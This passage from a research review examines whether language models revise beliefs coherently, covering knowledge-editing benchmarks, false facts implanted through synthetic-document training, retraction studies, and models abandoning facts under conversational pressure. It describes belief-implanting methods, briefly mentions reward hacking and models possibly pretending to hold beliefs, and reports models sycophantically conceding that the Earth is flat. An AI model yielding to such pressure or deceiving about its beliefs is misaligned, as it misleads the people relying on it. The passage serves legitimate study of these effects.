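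A coherence network would resist so poorly supported a claim. Suppose that "the tower is in Paris" explains three facts the model has learned, such as photographs of the tower beside the Seine, and that Paris and Rome contradict each other. With the default weights, iterating Thagard's equation gives these activations:

| How Rome enters the network | Rome | Paris | Each learned fact |
|---|---|---|---|
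| Not at all | – | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| As a bare claim | −0.44 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| As the explanation of one report | −0.33 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| With its activation held at 1 | 1 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| As the explanation of five new facts | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

ECHO rejects Rome as a bare claim, and adding one report in its favor barely changes that. A direct edit is more like holding Rome at 1 whatever the evidence. ECHO then rejects Paris, and the photographs beside the Seine become less believable, as prediction 2 requires. But if Paris explained five learned facts instead of three, ECHO would still accept it at 0.49, so a direct edit can leave a contradiction when the old belief has enough support. Synthetic documents are more like the last row because they give Rome its own evidence.

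### Testing for ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term "ripple effects" for the changes that should follow an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on facts from the database Wikidata. In one edit, the singer Prince gains a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question check whether the edit has spread far enough:

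- logical generalisation: Carminowe's siblings include Prince
- composition with the new object: the professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's
- composition with another subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe
- aliases: Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling

Two more tests check that the edit hasn't changed facts it should have left alone. The model should still identify Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and give the same answer as before when asked who his mother is.

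In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested whether three editing methods, including ROME, also updated facts related to the edited one. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Accuracy was at least 86.8% when questions referred to the subject by an alias. It was much lower on logical generalisation, especially for popular subjects. On that test, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them.

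In most failures, the edit changed the model's answer about a related fact without making it fit the new one. Of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, only 20.5% were the old answer. In 45% the model gave no real answer, such as "a mystery", and in 34.5% it gave something wrong or irrelevant. ROME also disturbed facts that should have stayed the same, preserving them only 37.6% of the time in GPT-2 XL.

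Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in LLaMA. LLaMA could evidently infer many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so ROME's failures there came largely from how it stored the fact.

In 2026, putting the new fact in the prompt still worked better than editing the model. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared methods on RippleEdits with Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieval, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt, scored 0.44. The direct editors ROME and AlphaEdit scored 0.15 and 0.17, and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, scored 0.14. A new method called INLAY scored 0.29. *MetaKE* (2026) describes a way to refine the value that an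 edit installs. This method improved on AlphaEdit for popular subjects in Llama 3 8B.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores ripple effects only for edits that succeeded. Between 18 and 99 of every 100 edits were scored, depending on the condition, so a method that succeeds only on easy edits can score well. Some edits don't even work for other wordings of the same fact. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), models edited with several facts about one subject recalled them in the form used for editing but not when asked a question about them.

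RippleEdits tests only part of prediction 2. The answers to its questions mostly follow from the edit by fixed rules about things such as families and places, so the questions test logic more than explanation. They also cover only what follows from the new fact, not what might have caused it.

### What a rational edit would be

RippleEdits has definite right answers because it uses fixed rules, but most edits don't have definite right answers. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with model editing as a whole.

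Several problems concern the new fact itself. If Obama and Trudeau turn out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. The editor usually supplies one sentence, with no source or evidence to help interpret it. The right response also depends on the model's other beliefs, which researchers rarely check before editing. Tracing every consequence also takes computation that the model may need for the task it is working on.

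Explanatory coherence offers some help in choosing among possible worlds, a choice that AGM leaves to a ranking of beliefs. The story that workers moved the tower to Rome is consistent with the records of the 1889 fair in Paris, whereas the story that the fair was in Rome contradicts them. The first story fits better with what we already accept, though the move itself needs explaining. To apply this rule to a language model, a researcher would have to know which facts the model accepts and how it connects them.

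The tests also have problems. Experts may disagree about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous, so a benchmark has no single correct probability to use. Some test items are too vague to be true or false. Most tests replace truths with falsehoods, but developers mainly want to correct errors, and an earlier study found that correcting errors was harder.

The remaining problems concern whether a model has a belief to edit. A model might be simulating many authors, in which case it is unclear whose opinion has changed. Or it might be more like a database, whose entries need not be consistent. Pre-training uses a fixed set of texts, so it may never teach a model to revise anything. Confidence is also ambiguous, because a model can assign 80% probability to "Cowboy Carter" as Beyoncé's latest album, or assign 100% probability to writing that it is 80% sure. An edit might change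 one kind of confidence without changing the other.

To get around some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata facts and made some properties depend on others. Where people studied, for instance, affected their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gets the probability of an occupation by averaging over schools:

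P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school).

Suppose 70% of one school's graduates become architects and 20% of another's do. If an edit changes a model's probability that someone attended the second school to 95% and the first to 5%, its probability that he is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.225.

After 5,000 separate edits, the language model always completed the edited sentence with the new answer, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed a second answer about the same person, it did so only 1% of the time. In one case, changing a person's university should also have changed their occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model still answered "Hollywood producer". The model also failed to accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it.

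This is the clearest failure of prediction 2, because a person's education helps explain their occupation and the right answer is known. But the model was tiny and had not learned what "not" and "and" mean, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Betz and Richardson's equally simple models did adjust related beliefs after using a new sentence in text they generated, a step that Hase and colleagues' test did not include.

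### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues tested much larger changes in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four classes of decreasing plausibility:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
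| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared synthetic documents with two other methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, for which they used the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, which accepts only short facts, so they broke each universe context into single sentences.

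They first tested generality, which is whether the model uses the fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. For the cake example, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and they excluded ambiguous replies. Synthetic documents and prompting both did well, except on some egregious facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, and rewording each sentence in more ways didn't help. Direct editing methods like AlphaEdit are at a disadvantage here because their designers meant them to change single associations, not stories.

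The second part tested how robust the belief was. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the false fact only in a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and often defended it with supporting details from the universe context. They were again weakest on the egregious class. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

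Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and no method of lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. The model switched between the true and the false claim in at most 10% of its attempts. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious falsehoods and towards the falsehood on plausible ones, as a coherence model would predict. But if written reasoning let a model settle as ECHO does, it should have switched more often.

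For the third part, the researchers used probes. Probes trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false, after both prompting and document training. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on all but one subject, then tested them on the remaining subject. After document training, the probes missed only the falsehoods about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because synthetic documents contain unusually many words of surprise and a probe might respond to those.

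Synthetic documents were the only method to do well on all three parts. This is good evidence for prediction 2 in one direction, from a fact to its consequences. It also supports prediction 1 for changes in the weights. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer predicted how well the implant would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, but this result doesn't separate explanation from probability.

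A model might also only be pretending to hold an implanted belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern about all implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed it by telling an ordinary model to pretend that the false facts were true. That model did well on direct questions but stopped pretending when told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the trained models mostly continued to treat the false facts as true.

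### False facts and the decisions that use them

Later studies have found shallower beliefs. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They tested whether the models would use the false fact in a game. The board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is in a given set of four cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers.

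When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, their answers led to it only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for models trained the same way on true statements. Yet the question "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" is only one logical step from the fact.

The models' answers didn't consistently fit the true capital either. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Some of its answers fitted Paris and others fitted Berlin, so the rule often picked a third city, which would not have happened if the answers had all fitted the same capital.

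Correcting a fact can also fail to restore whatever depended on it. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on false statements in place of true ones, then on the true ones. The model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. ECHO has no counterpart to this damage, because deleting a proposition returns its network to the earlier state.

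Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Of the trained models' 36 answers, 15 included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, but only seven of those gave the figure of 183. After neutral training, one of 36 answers included the claim.

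A further experiment suggests that the causal story survived mainly because the models were repeating the relationship they had read, not because it explained the fires. Models trained on passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" made the claim in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the true number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Models trained on passages that mentioned charges never made it. Each condition had only three training runs.

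*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests neighbouring beliefs more directly. Its author trained two Llama 3 models on documents about three egregiously false claims and used probes to estimate their confidence in related statements. One claim was that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, which would probably have led schools to update their science lessons. In the model with 3 billion weights, confidence in such consequences rose for all three claims, but so did confidence in some unrelated statements. The effect was more selective in the model with 8 billion weights, where confidence in the consequences clearly rose only for the claim that the results of mathematics depend on where you are. That model's confidence in false baking instructions rose by 0.38, while its confidence in their consequences fell by 0.02.

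Beliefs that started near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, which seems to contradict prediction 1. But after training, the probe also separated plainly true statements from plainly false ones less sharply. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. This would pull extreme scores towards the middle whatever the model believes. It can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated statements showed no such trend. Still, each set had only 20 statements, so the result is weak evidence against the prediction.

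Two other studies adapt the tests of depth. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Learning to do this can lead to wider misbehaviour, and an implanted belief about reward hacking did not prevent that misbehaviour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat facts in a marked part of its prompt as true, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than plain prompting, but under repeated objections the beliefs were weaker than ones implanted with 10,000 documents each.

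### Coherence, or the number and variety of texts

Slocum and colleagues' models used false facts widely, while Tian and Rizoiu's barely used them. The training text is a likely cause, since Slocum and colleagues used varied documents and Tian and Rizoiu used short, similar sentences. Differences in model size and in the tests may also have contributed.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety separately by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. Since the universe context already included the supporting evidence and consequences, a coherent account was not enough to make the model use a fact when answering related questions.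 Varied documents may have helped simply by spelling out more consequences. For example, an article on bakery safety that assumes ovens at 450°F comes close to answering one of the test questions.

False beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious ones kept growing stronger with more. Repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, for the same amount of training, did not weaken belief in plausible facts, but it lowered belief in one egregious fact from 80% to 50%. We would expect these results if new text has to outweigh old text, even if the model doesn't seek coherence.

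Two results count against the idea that models update their beliefs by coherence. In the first, the researchers added a warning to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A reader who judged by coherence would take the warning as the explanation for the document's claim and lose the reason to believe it. The warning reduced belief in egregious facts but had almost no effect on the others, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. In the second, replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them, made no difference to belief. People and coherence networks can discount a claim because of where it came from, but models seem to do this very little during training.

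The documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context, while making them more realistic hardly helped. This is some evidence for coherence, but a learner that only counted statements would also do worse if the documents contradicted one another.

Similarity is another possible explanation for why edits spread. Facts that explain one another are often similar too, so spread through similarity can look like coherence. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between facts in a model's internal numbers. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether an edit spreads better between two facts when training on each would change the weights in similar ways. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations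 affected political answers less as the questions became more distant in meaning.

To separate these accounts, a researcher could choose two statements that are equally similar to the false fact and equally probable beforehand, but make sure the fact would explain only one of them. Neither statement should appear in any training document. If the model came to accept the explained statement more readily than the other, with the number and variety of documents unchanged, coherence would have contributed to the change. The same design could test the neglected direction by asking about a cause of the false fact instead of a consequence.

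## Corrections and retractions in conversation

A correction in conversation leaves the earlier claim in a language model's context, where the model can still draw on it. Similarly, people usually remember a claim after learning that it was wrong. Prediction 3 is that a retracted explanation should keep most of its influence until another explanation replaces it. Prediction 4, which concerns giving up too much, is that a conclusion should survive the loss of one support if the others are sufficient.

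### The warehouse fire

When a retracted claim continues to affect people's inferences, psychologists call this the "continued influence effect". Johnson and Seifert studied it in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), using a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Students read that a short circuit had occurred near a closet containing oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. They then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on carelessly stored paint and gas.

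The first experiment had 61 students. Those who never saw a correction gave an average of 3.88 such answers, and those who saw one gave 3.40, which was not a significant difference. A third group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, and that the closet was empty. These students gave an average of only 1.13 such answers, although 80% of them could recall what the shop sold. Mentioning the materials therefore had little influence unless they were somewhere they could have caused the fire.

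A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether an alternative cause makes a correction work better. Two of the groups learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

| What students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
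| Paint and gas, then a correction and the rags | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet from the start, and the rags | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The bare correction had almost no effect, even though 95% of the students who received it remembered it. Students who read about the rags as well as the correction relied on paint and gas only slightly more than students who had never read about either. This matches prediction 3. But every group that read about the rags also read either a correction or, from the start, that the closet was empty. Evidence of arson might have reduced reliance on paint and gas by itself, so we can't tell how much of the fall depended on combining it with the correction.

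The alternative didn't eliminate the claim's influence either. Students who read about the rags after a correction still referred directly to the paint and gas 3.25 times on average, compared with 3.71 times after a bare correction. Asking students directly about the cause would have missed most of this influence. In the first experiment, only 13.1% of all the students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, but 64.5% referred to them at least once without mentioning the correction.

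Johnson and Seifert published a longer series of experiments in 1994. In the best known of them, students who read the false claim and its correction differed by about one and a half standard deviations from students who never read the claim. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek repeated that experiment with 44 French speakers in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (2023) and also found the effect.

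In a 2019 study by Connor Desai and Reimers, the comparison group read the correction but not the original claim. The correction mentioned that the closet had reportedly contained paint and gas, and these readers referred to paint and gas as often as those who had read both. One explanation is that denying a claim can introduce it. Another, which Laurent and colleagues raise, is that people may think of such materials without prompting. In either case, some of what looks like continued influence may not require that anyone first believed the claim.

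Averages over many studies suggest a smaller effect than the fire story does. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Misinformation still had an effect after a correction, but the correlation was only 0.05 in size and barely significant. The meta-analysis also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, and less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source or when people had heard it several times. ECHO can represent a credible source with a stronger evidence link, but it has no natural way to represent repetition.

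Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief overall (a correlation of 0.35) and a larger one when they appealed to coherence (0.55). Coherence here is a feature of the corrective message, which may not match Thagard's definition. Corrections also worked much better against misinformation that researchers had made up (0.48) than against real misinformation (0.14), so results from studies of invented events, such as fires, may not apply to politics or medicine.

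Psychologists still disagree about how to average the effects of corrections across studies. Chan and Albarracin had pooled studies of debunking, belief perseverance and continued influence. In 2025, Butler and colleagues disputed their analysis, arguing that corrections of science misinformation are effective. Chan and Albarracin (2025) responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

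### A gap in the story or a failure of memory

Continued influence has two main explanations, which could both be true. According to the model-updating account, readers build a mental picture of the event and revise it only partly, because removing the paint and gas would leave the explosions without a cause. According to the retrieval-failure account, readers store both the claim and its correction, and the two compete when a question comes up. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes this second account as one in which people retrieve the misinformation but not its correction.

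In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to distinguish between explanations of the continued influence effect with 435 participants. Participants read a news report that blamed a company's toxic chemicals for dead fish at a waterworks, then retracted the accusation. The sources were either credible journalists or bloggers with little credibility. Some participants learned how credible each source was just before reading its statement, and others learned only afterwards. If the effect arises when people search their memory for an answer, learning about the sources afterwards should still change their judgments.

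Late information about the sources made no difference. When participants knew about the sources in advance, a credible accuser strengthened the continued influence effect and a credible retractor weakened it. During the report, Hey and colleagues also asked participants how they interpreted events. These interpretations fully accounted for the influence of the accuser's credibility on the final judgments, and partly accounted for the retractor's. This is good evidence that people's picture of the event matters, but the questions may have encouraged participants to build a more complete picture than ordinary readers would. Hey and colleagues also found some effects that model updating alone could not explain.

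Evidence from other tasks also fits the causal gap explanation. Studies that retract an accusation about someone's character have had mixed results. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests this may be because such an accusation persists only when it coheres with other information about the person. Many of these experiments describe a series of unrelated acts, so the accusation explains nothing and removing it leaves no gap. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), telling people about the continued influence effect beforehand reduced their reliance on retracted information but did not eliminate it.

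A person may forget a correction between reading it and answering a question, but in a short conversation the correction stays in a language model's context. The model can still give it too little weight. If models show the continued influence of a retracted claim, ordinary forgetting can't be the reason.

### What ECHO does with the fire

In this ECHO model of the fire, the hypothesis that paint and gas were carelessly stored explains three observations: the fire, the explosions and the toxic fumes. The retraction is a fourth observation, which contradicts that hypothesis. Arson explains the same three observations and competes with the paint and gas hypothesis, but no observation contradicts it. Johnson and Seifert did not use ECHO. The figures below are activations of the paint and gas hypothesis, calculated by iterating Thagard's equation with his default weights.

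| | No alternative | Arson as alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Retraction | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The retraction alone lowers the hypothesis's activation by only 0.03, because the hypothesis also inhibits the retraction. The retraction receives 0.04 from the evidence unit but loses 0.06 × 0.54 = 0.032 to the hypothesis, so it settles at 0.13. When arson is added, it weakens the hypothesis enough for the retraction to reach 0.30. Together, the retraction and arson lower the hypothesis's activation by 0.26, about twice the sum of their separate effects (0.03 for the retraction and 0.10 for arson).

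ECHO therefore reproduces the finding that a correction is weak on its own but strong when it comes with an alternative. It is less accurate about how far people give up the retracted claim. Students who read about the rags relied on paint and gas almost as little as those who had never read the claim, but in ECHO the paint and gas hypothesis is still accepted at 0.31. Entering the rags as a fourth observation, which only arson explains, lowers that value to 0.20. In the broken window example, where the retracted explanation covered two observations instead of three, the same combination of denial and alternative lowered its value to −0.35. ECHO thus predicts that a false explanation is harder to replace the more observations it explained. A researcher could test this by adding puzzling facts to the fire story.

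The result also depends on how strong the retraction is. The students read that a police investigator had issued the correction, which might justify a stronger evidence link. Doubling that link to 0.08 lowers the paint and gas hypothesis to 0.38 even without an alternative. Prediction 3 should therefore hold best for weak retractions, but Thagard's theory does not specify how strong the link for a police investigator's correction should be.

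### Overridden statements in language models

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) directly tests for continued influence in language models. A typical prompt stated that a meeting was on Thursday, then "Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It ended with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday" as the next word. In a control version, the first sentence said that a dinner, not the meeting, was on Thursday, so "Thursday" still appeared in the text. The study used 200 such items and nine models with up to 70 billion weights.

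In eight of the nine models, the overridden statement multiplied the odds of the wrong day, "Thursday", against the right one, "Monday", by about 1.8 to 10 (0.6 to 2.3 nats). In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered those odds. The eight models may still have usually answered "Monday", because odds that start at 1 to 1,000 are only 1 to 100 after being multiplied by 10.

The researchers then blocked attention between parts of the text. In six models, the overridden sentence still influenced the final answer when the answer could not attend to it. The influence disappeared only when the researchers blocked all later text, including the correction, from attending to that sentence. The old value therefore reached the answer through the later text. This loosely resembles the model-updating account, because the error enters while the model is processing the correction and not only when it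 retrieves an answer.

The resemblance to people stops there, because the day of a meeting doesn't explain anything in these prompts. In the fire story, claims that explained nothing had little influence on people. The correction also always included a new day, so the experiment measures what remains after a replacement, not how much more would remain if the correction were only that the meeting was not on Thursday.

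To test prediction 3, a researcher could adapt the four versions of the broken window case to invented stories like the warehouse fire. The questions should require inferences, such as what the fire brigade should have brought, because asking people directly about the cause revealed little of the effect. The test must include the version with an alternative but no retraction, which Johnson and Seifert left out.

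### Answers that should survive a retraction

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested what happens to a conclusion when one of its supports is withdrawn. In their selection task, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority and scores 9, while A scores 7 and C scores 5. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The correct answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

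They tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also adapted bAbI, a test of tracking a changing situation, and two tests of logical reasoning, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The models gave their second answer either directly or after brief written reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, reasoning |
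|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The selection task is the clearest case because every first answer was right. When models answered directly, they gave up a correct and still justified choice more than half the time. Models showed a similar weakness on the logical tasks, but those results are harder to interpret because the models often got the first question wrong. On bAbI, direct answers were worse when the answer should change, so models don't give up their answers too readily on every task.

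The averages also hide large differences between models. On the selection task, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.1% of the answers it should have kept, while Qwen3-14B kept only 17.1% but was right every time the answer should have changed. A model that took the withdrawal of B's priority to mean that B was no longer eligible would get results close to Qwen's. It would pick the best of the other candidates, which is right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should not. Park and colleagues found this mistake in some of the written reasoning, where a model compared only the two remaining candidates.

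Prediction 4 fails for most of these models, at least when they answer without reasoning. In ECHO, a hypothesis that loses one of its two observations is still accepted. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points on answers that should not change. We would expect this if a model needs written steps to reconsider the remaining evidence. But the selection task uses an explicit rule, and B's score doesn't explain, in Thagard's sense, why B should be chosen. The result is therefore stronger evidence against coherence as a general description of these models than against any claim about explanations in particular.

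Telling the models what to do helped much less. In five models answering directly, instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on answers that should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the selection task but fell slightly on FOLIO.

Finetuning on examples of the same task had a far larger effect. Average gains on answers that should stay the same ranged from 31.5 to 53.2 points across the four tasks, and all five models reached at least 98.8% on the selection task. However, training on the selection task improved such answers by only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI. The models had mostly learned to handle one kind of retraction. If they had learned to check for remaining support in general, we would expect larger gains on the other tasks.

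These models abandon a conclusion that still has other support. This is nearly the reverse of the error people make about the fire, when they keep using a withdrawn claim. The two errors concern different propositions, so a system could make both. The old day of the meeting continued to influence most models, and many models dropped B too readily. Park and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, who might also drop B too readily. Someone who withdraws a statement and then repeats a question seems to hint that the answer has changed. An experimenter could measure the effect of this hint by withdrawing an irrelevant statement and asking again.

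### Keeping an answer and overreacting to advice

The models in Park and colleagues' study could see their own first answers, which might have made them reluctant to change. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of seeing an earlier answer. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another language model, and then made a final choice. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could set its answer and stated accuracy. They left the model's first answer visible in some conversations and replaced it with "xx" in others.

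Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its initial answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing the initial answer raised the model's confidence even when the adviser gave no opinion, although that answer added no new information, since the same weights had produced it from the same question.

Simple copying doesn't explain this boost. In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was checking the answer against the question. ECHO could produce a similar boost if we entered the earlier answer as an observation explained by the hypothesis that the answer is correct, but this would count the same evidence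 twice.

Gemma also reacted too strongly to disagreement when its first answer was hidden. The right response is easy to calculate for a choice between two options. If the model has confidence c in its answer and an adviser with accuracy q disagrees, the model's confidence should become

c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q].

With c = 0.9 and q = 0.7, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's actual thresholds, below which it switched more than half the time, were much higher:

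| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below | Switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should have no effect. On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires. Supporting advice raised it only about 1.1 times as much as the rule requires. Kumaran and colleagues found the same preference for visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to disagreement.

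A coherence shift should make a model discount evidence that conflicts with its conclusion, so the strong reaction to opposing advice is hard to attribute to coherence. The increase in confidence from seeing an earlier answer fits coherence better. These questions aren't a severe test of ECHO, though, because a city's latitude explains little else that the model is likely to have learned. A belief with so little support should be easy to change. Giving the same advice about facts with many consequences would be more informative.

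### Pressure without evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose facts with far more support. They tried to make models abandon five: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They define a core belief as one that many others depend on, so giving it up would require widespread changes. In ECHO, a belief that explains many observations similarly changes little when one report contradicts it.

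The researchers used four kinds of pressure over 20 turns of conversation, and deliberately gave the models no evidence against these facts. They appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a model can know anything, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticised the way it argued. In one conversation, for example, the user first persuaded the model that its convictions were only statistical products of its training data, then argued that it couldn't be sure about the Moon landings.

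All eight models from October 2025 gave up each of the facts in at least one conversation, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted longer. Appeals to friendship in particular worked less well on them, but arguments about how a language model can know anything eventually succeeded against them too.

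These results show that the models could give way, but they don't measure how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any of the five. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, even if the model never accepted the falsehood. Some models returned to the fact later in the conversation.

A coherence model can sometimes suspend judgment. An argument that a language model's training data is not evidence challenges data priority itself. If we disconnect all three observations about the fire from ECHO's evidence unit and restart the network, every activation stays at 0, so ECHO neither accepts nor rejects anything. If we disconnect them after the network has settled, the paint and gas hypothesis and the observations continue to support one another, and the hypothesis stays at 0.34. ECHO does not accept an unsupported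 contrary claim in either case. A coherence model could therefore explain why a language model stops affirming that the Earth is round, but not why DeepSeek Reasoner replied, after an appeal to its trust, that the Earth is flat.

GPT-4o also conceded that the Earth is flat, then described ships receding into the distance without dipping below the horizon and a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues see this as a sign that the change had spread to related claims, as prediction 2 requires, but the descriptions could equally be fiction. They excluded replies that a model openly presented as hypothetical, but accept that a model might have been playing along with the user without saying so.

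The study also can't show that these facts have no special protection, because Sokol and colleagues did not apply the same pressure to minor facts, which the models might have abandoned sooner. They also did not apply it to people. They mention a study by Kim and Thorne that compared central facts with peripheral ones by giving models contradictions to explain. The models sometimes preferred explanations that preserved the central facts, but often treated all claims as equally open to revision. A better test of coherence would apply identical pressure to two facts that a model is equally confident about, only one of which explains much else.

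### Yielding to evidence and yielding to the user

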